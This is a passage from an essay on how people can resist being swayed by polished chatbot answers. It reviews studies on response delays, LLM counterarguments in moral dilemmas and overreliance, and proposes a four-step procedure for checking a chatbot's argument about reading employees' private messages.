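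The plain warnings worked even though people rarely flagged the manipulation themselves. For the laptop argument, a similar program might mark the claim that consent "plainly extends" to private messages and prompt readers to check what supports it. But it would first have to detect the missing step, which may be harder than detecting flattery. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence.

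### A slower reply

Delaying an AI's answer is the simplest kind of forcing, but users may not spend the delay thinking about their question. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for three tasks, either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, such as helping a friend with a career change. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply.

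People rated the replies as more thoughtful after longer waits. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.76 for 2 seconds, 6.09 for 9 seconds and 6.11 for 20 seconds. Replies after 9 seconds also seemed more useful than those after 2 seconds. The researchers had added the delays, so a longer wait did not mean the model had done more work.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Some others said delays led them to write fuller prompts or double-check the replies. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people caught more errors, and they cite earlier work in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. Still, their own results suggest that an unexplained wait, like a confident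 tone, can make an answer seem better without improving it.

A delay before the reply also comes too early for the reader to examine the argument. Corral and Rutchick found that a pause influenced moral judgments more when it came after the arguments than before them. A chatbot could use the wait before its reply to ask the manager for a first judgment, then pause again after showing its argument, before letting the manager act on it.

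### Tests on moral dilemmas

Tests with moral dilemmas give some idea of how far an early judgment protects people. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults to judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas and to rate their confidence and the difficulty of each judgment. ChatGPT then argued against each participant's answers.

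In the switch dilemma, 32.3% of participants changed sides, and in the footbridge dilemma, 36.9% did. Older adults tended to change sides more often, and their ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to move towards the AI's position. People who were less confident or found the judgment harder were also easier to sway. General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides, although it had predicted who followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

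Changing sides is not necessarily a mistake. Tamura and colleagues designed the counterarguments to raise rational objections from several perspectives, and people who have overlooked something important should reconsider. The experiment examined changes of mind and did not test whether people could tell a sound objection from a flawed one. People may also change their answers when they judge the same dilemma again, even without a counterargument.

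The result shows that an AI can still strongly influence people's moral judgments after they have committed to them. In the laptop-sale experiment by Landes and colleagues, people also answered first, and the advice still shifted their judgments. None of these comparisons included people who gave no first answer, so an early judgment may still offer some protection.

### A review procedure for the laptop argument

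A reader can combine these ideas into a four-step procedure that requires no special interface or answer key. Researchers have tested only parts of it, mostly on other material.

Before asking the chatbot, the manager writes down a provisional answer and the reason for it: "Probably not, because the policy doesn't mention private messages." The manager also notes what would change that answer, such as a clause that clearly permits the reading. The manager can then see more easily whether the chatbot has supplied what was missing or only made its absence less noticeable.

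**Restate the argument as bare premises.** The manager closes the chatbot's answer and writes out the argument in plain sentences:

1. Staff accepted the laptop policy.
2. Anyone who accepts the policy agrees to have their private messages read.
3. So staff agreed to have their private messages read.
4. If staff agreed, the company may read the messages.
5. So the company may read the messages.

Restating the argument goes further than deleting idle words, because the manager has to write the connection between policy and consent as a separate claim. It also makes the argument easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, totaling 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. The manager should do the restating, since a chatbot could cover a missing connection with another smooth phrase.

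The manager should **name the weakest step**, which is line 2 because the policy covers passwords, software and repairs. The manager should then ask what would make that line true and look for it in the policy. Asking the chatbot to defend the line is a weaker check. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot sometimes hesitated and asked it follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information that the researchers had planted in its replies.

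Every argument has a weakest step, so finding it is not enough reason to reject the argument. In the sound version of the laptop argument, where staff accepted a clause about private messages, line 2 is well supported and the manager should accept that staff agreed. Someone who rejects both versions has become stricter but no better at telling them apart. The manager should also look at line 4, because the friends and relatives who wrote many of the messages did not agree to anything.

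The manager rereads the chatbot's answer to check that the restatement is fair, since a skilled writer may have given a reason that the manager missed the first time. The polished laptop answer, however, adds only the word "plainly" in support of line 2. The manager should write down a judgment of the weak step before rereading, because rereading also makes the claims more familiar.

The table separates what researchers have tested from what the procedure assumes.

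| Step | What researchers have tested | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | People who answered first often still switched, on factual questions (Jones and colleagues) and on moral dilemmas (Tamura and colleagues) | That a written reason helps people notice a flaw in a moral argument |
| Restate the argument as bare premises | Trying to explain a phenomenon made circular explanations with jargon less satisfying (Cruz and Lombrozo) | That restating a moral argument reveals a missing step |
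| Name the weakest step | Related checks on AI plans gave mixed results (Ghosh and colleagues) | That readers choose the right step and still accept sound arguments |
| Reread the original | Familiar product claims did not seem truer to people who had judged them at first sight (Bell and colleagues) | That rereading corrects unfair restatements without restoring the effect of polish |

The full procedure takes longer than reading the answer, and the results for AI plans don't show that more checks are always better. A manager with only a few minutes should probably keep the restatement and the search for the weakest step, because these are the parts that require looking at how the policy is supposed to lead to consent.
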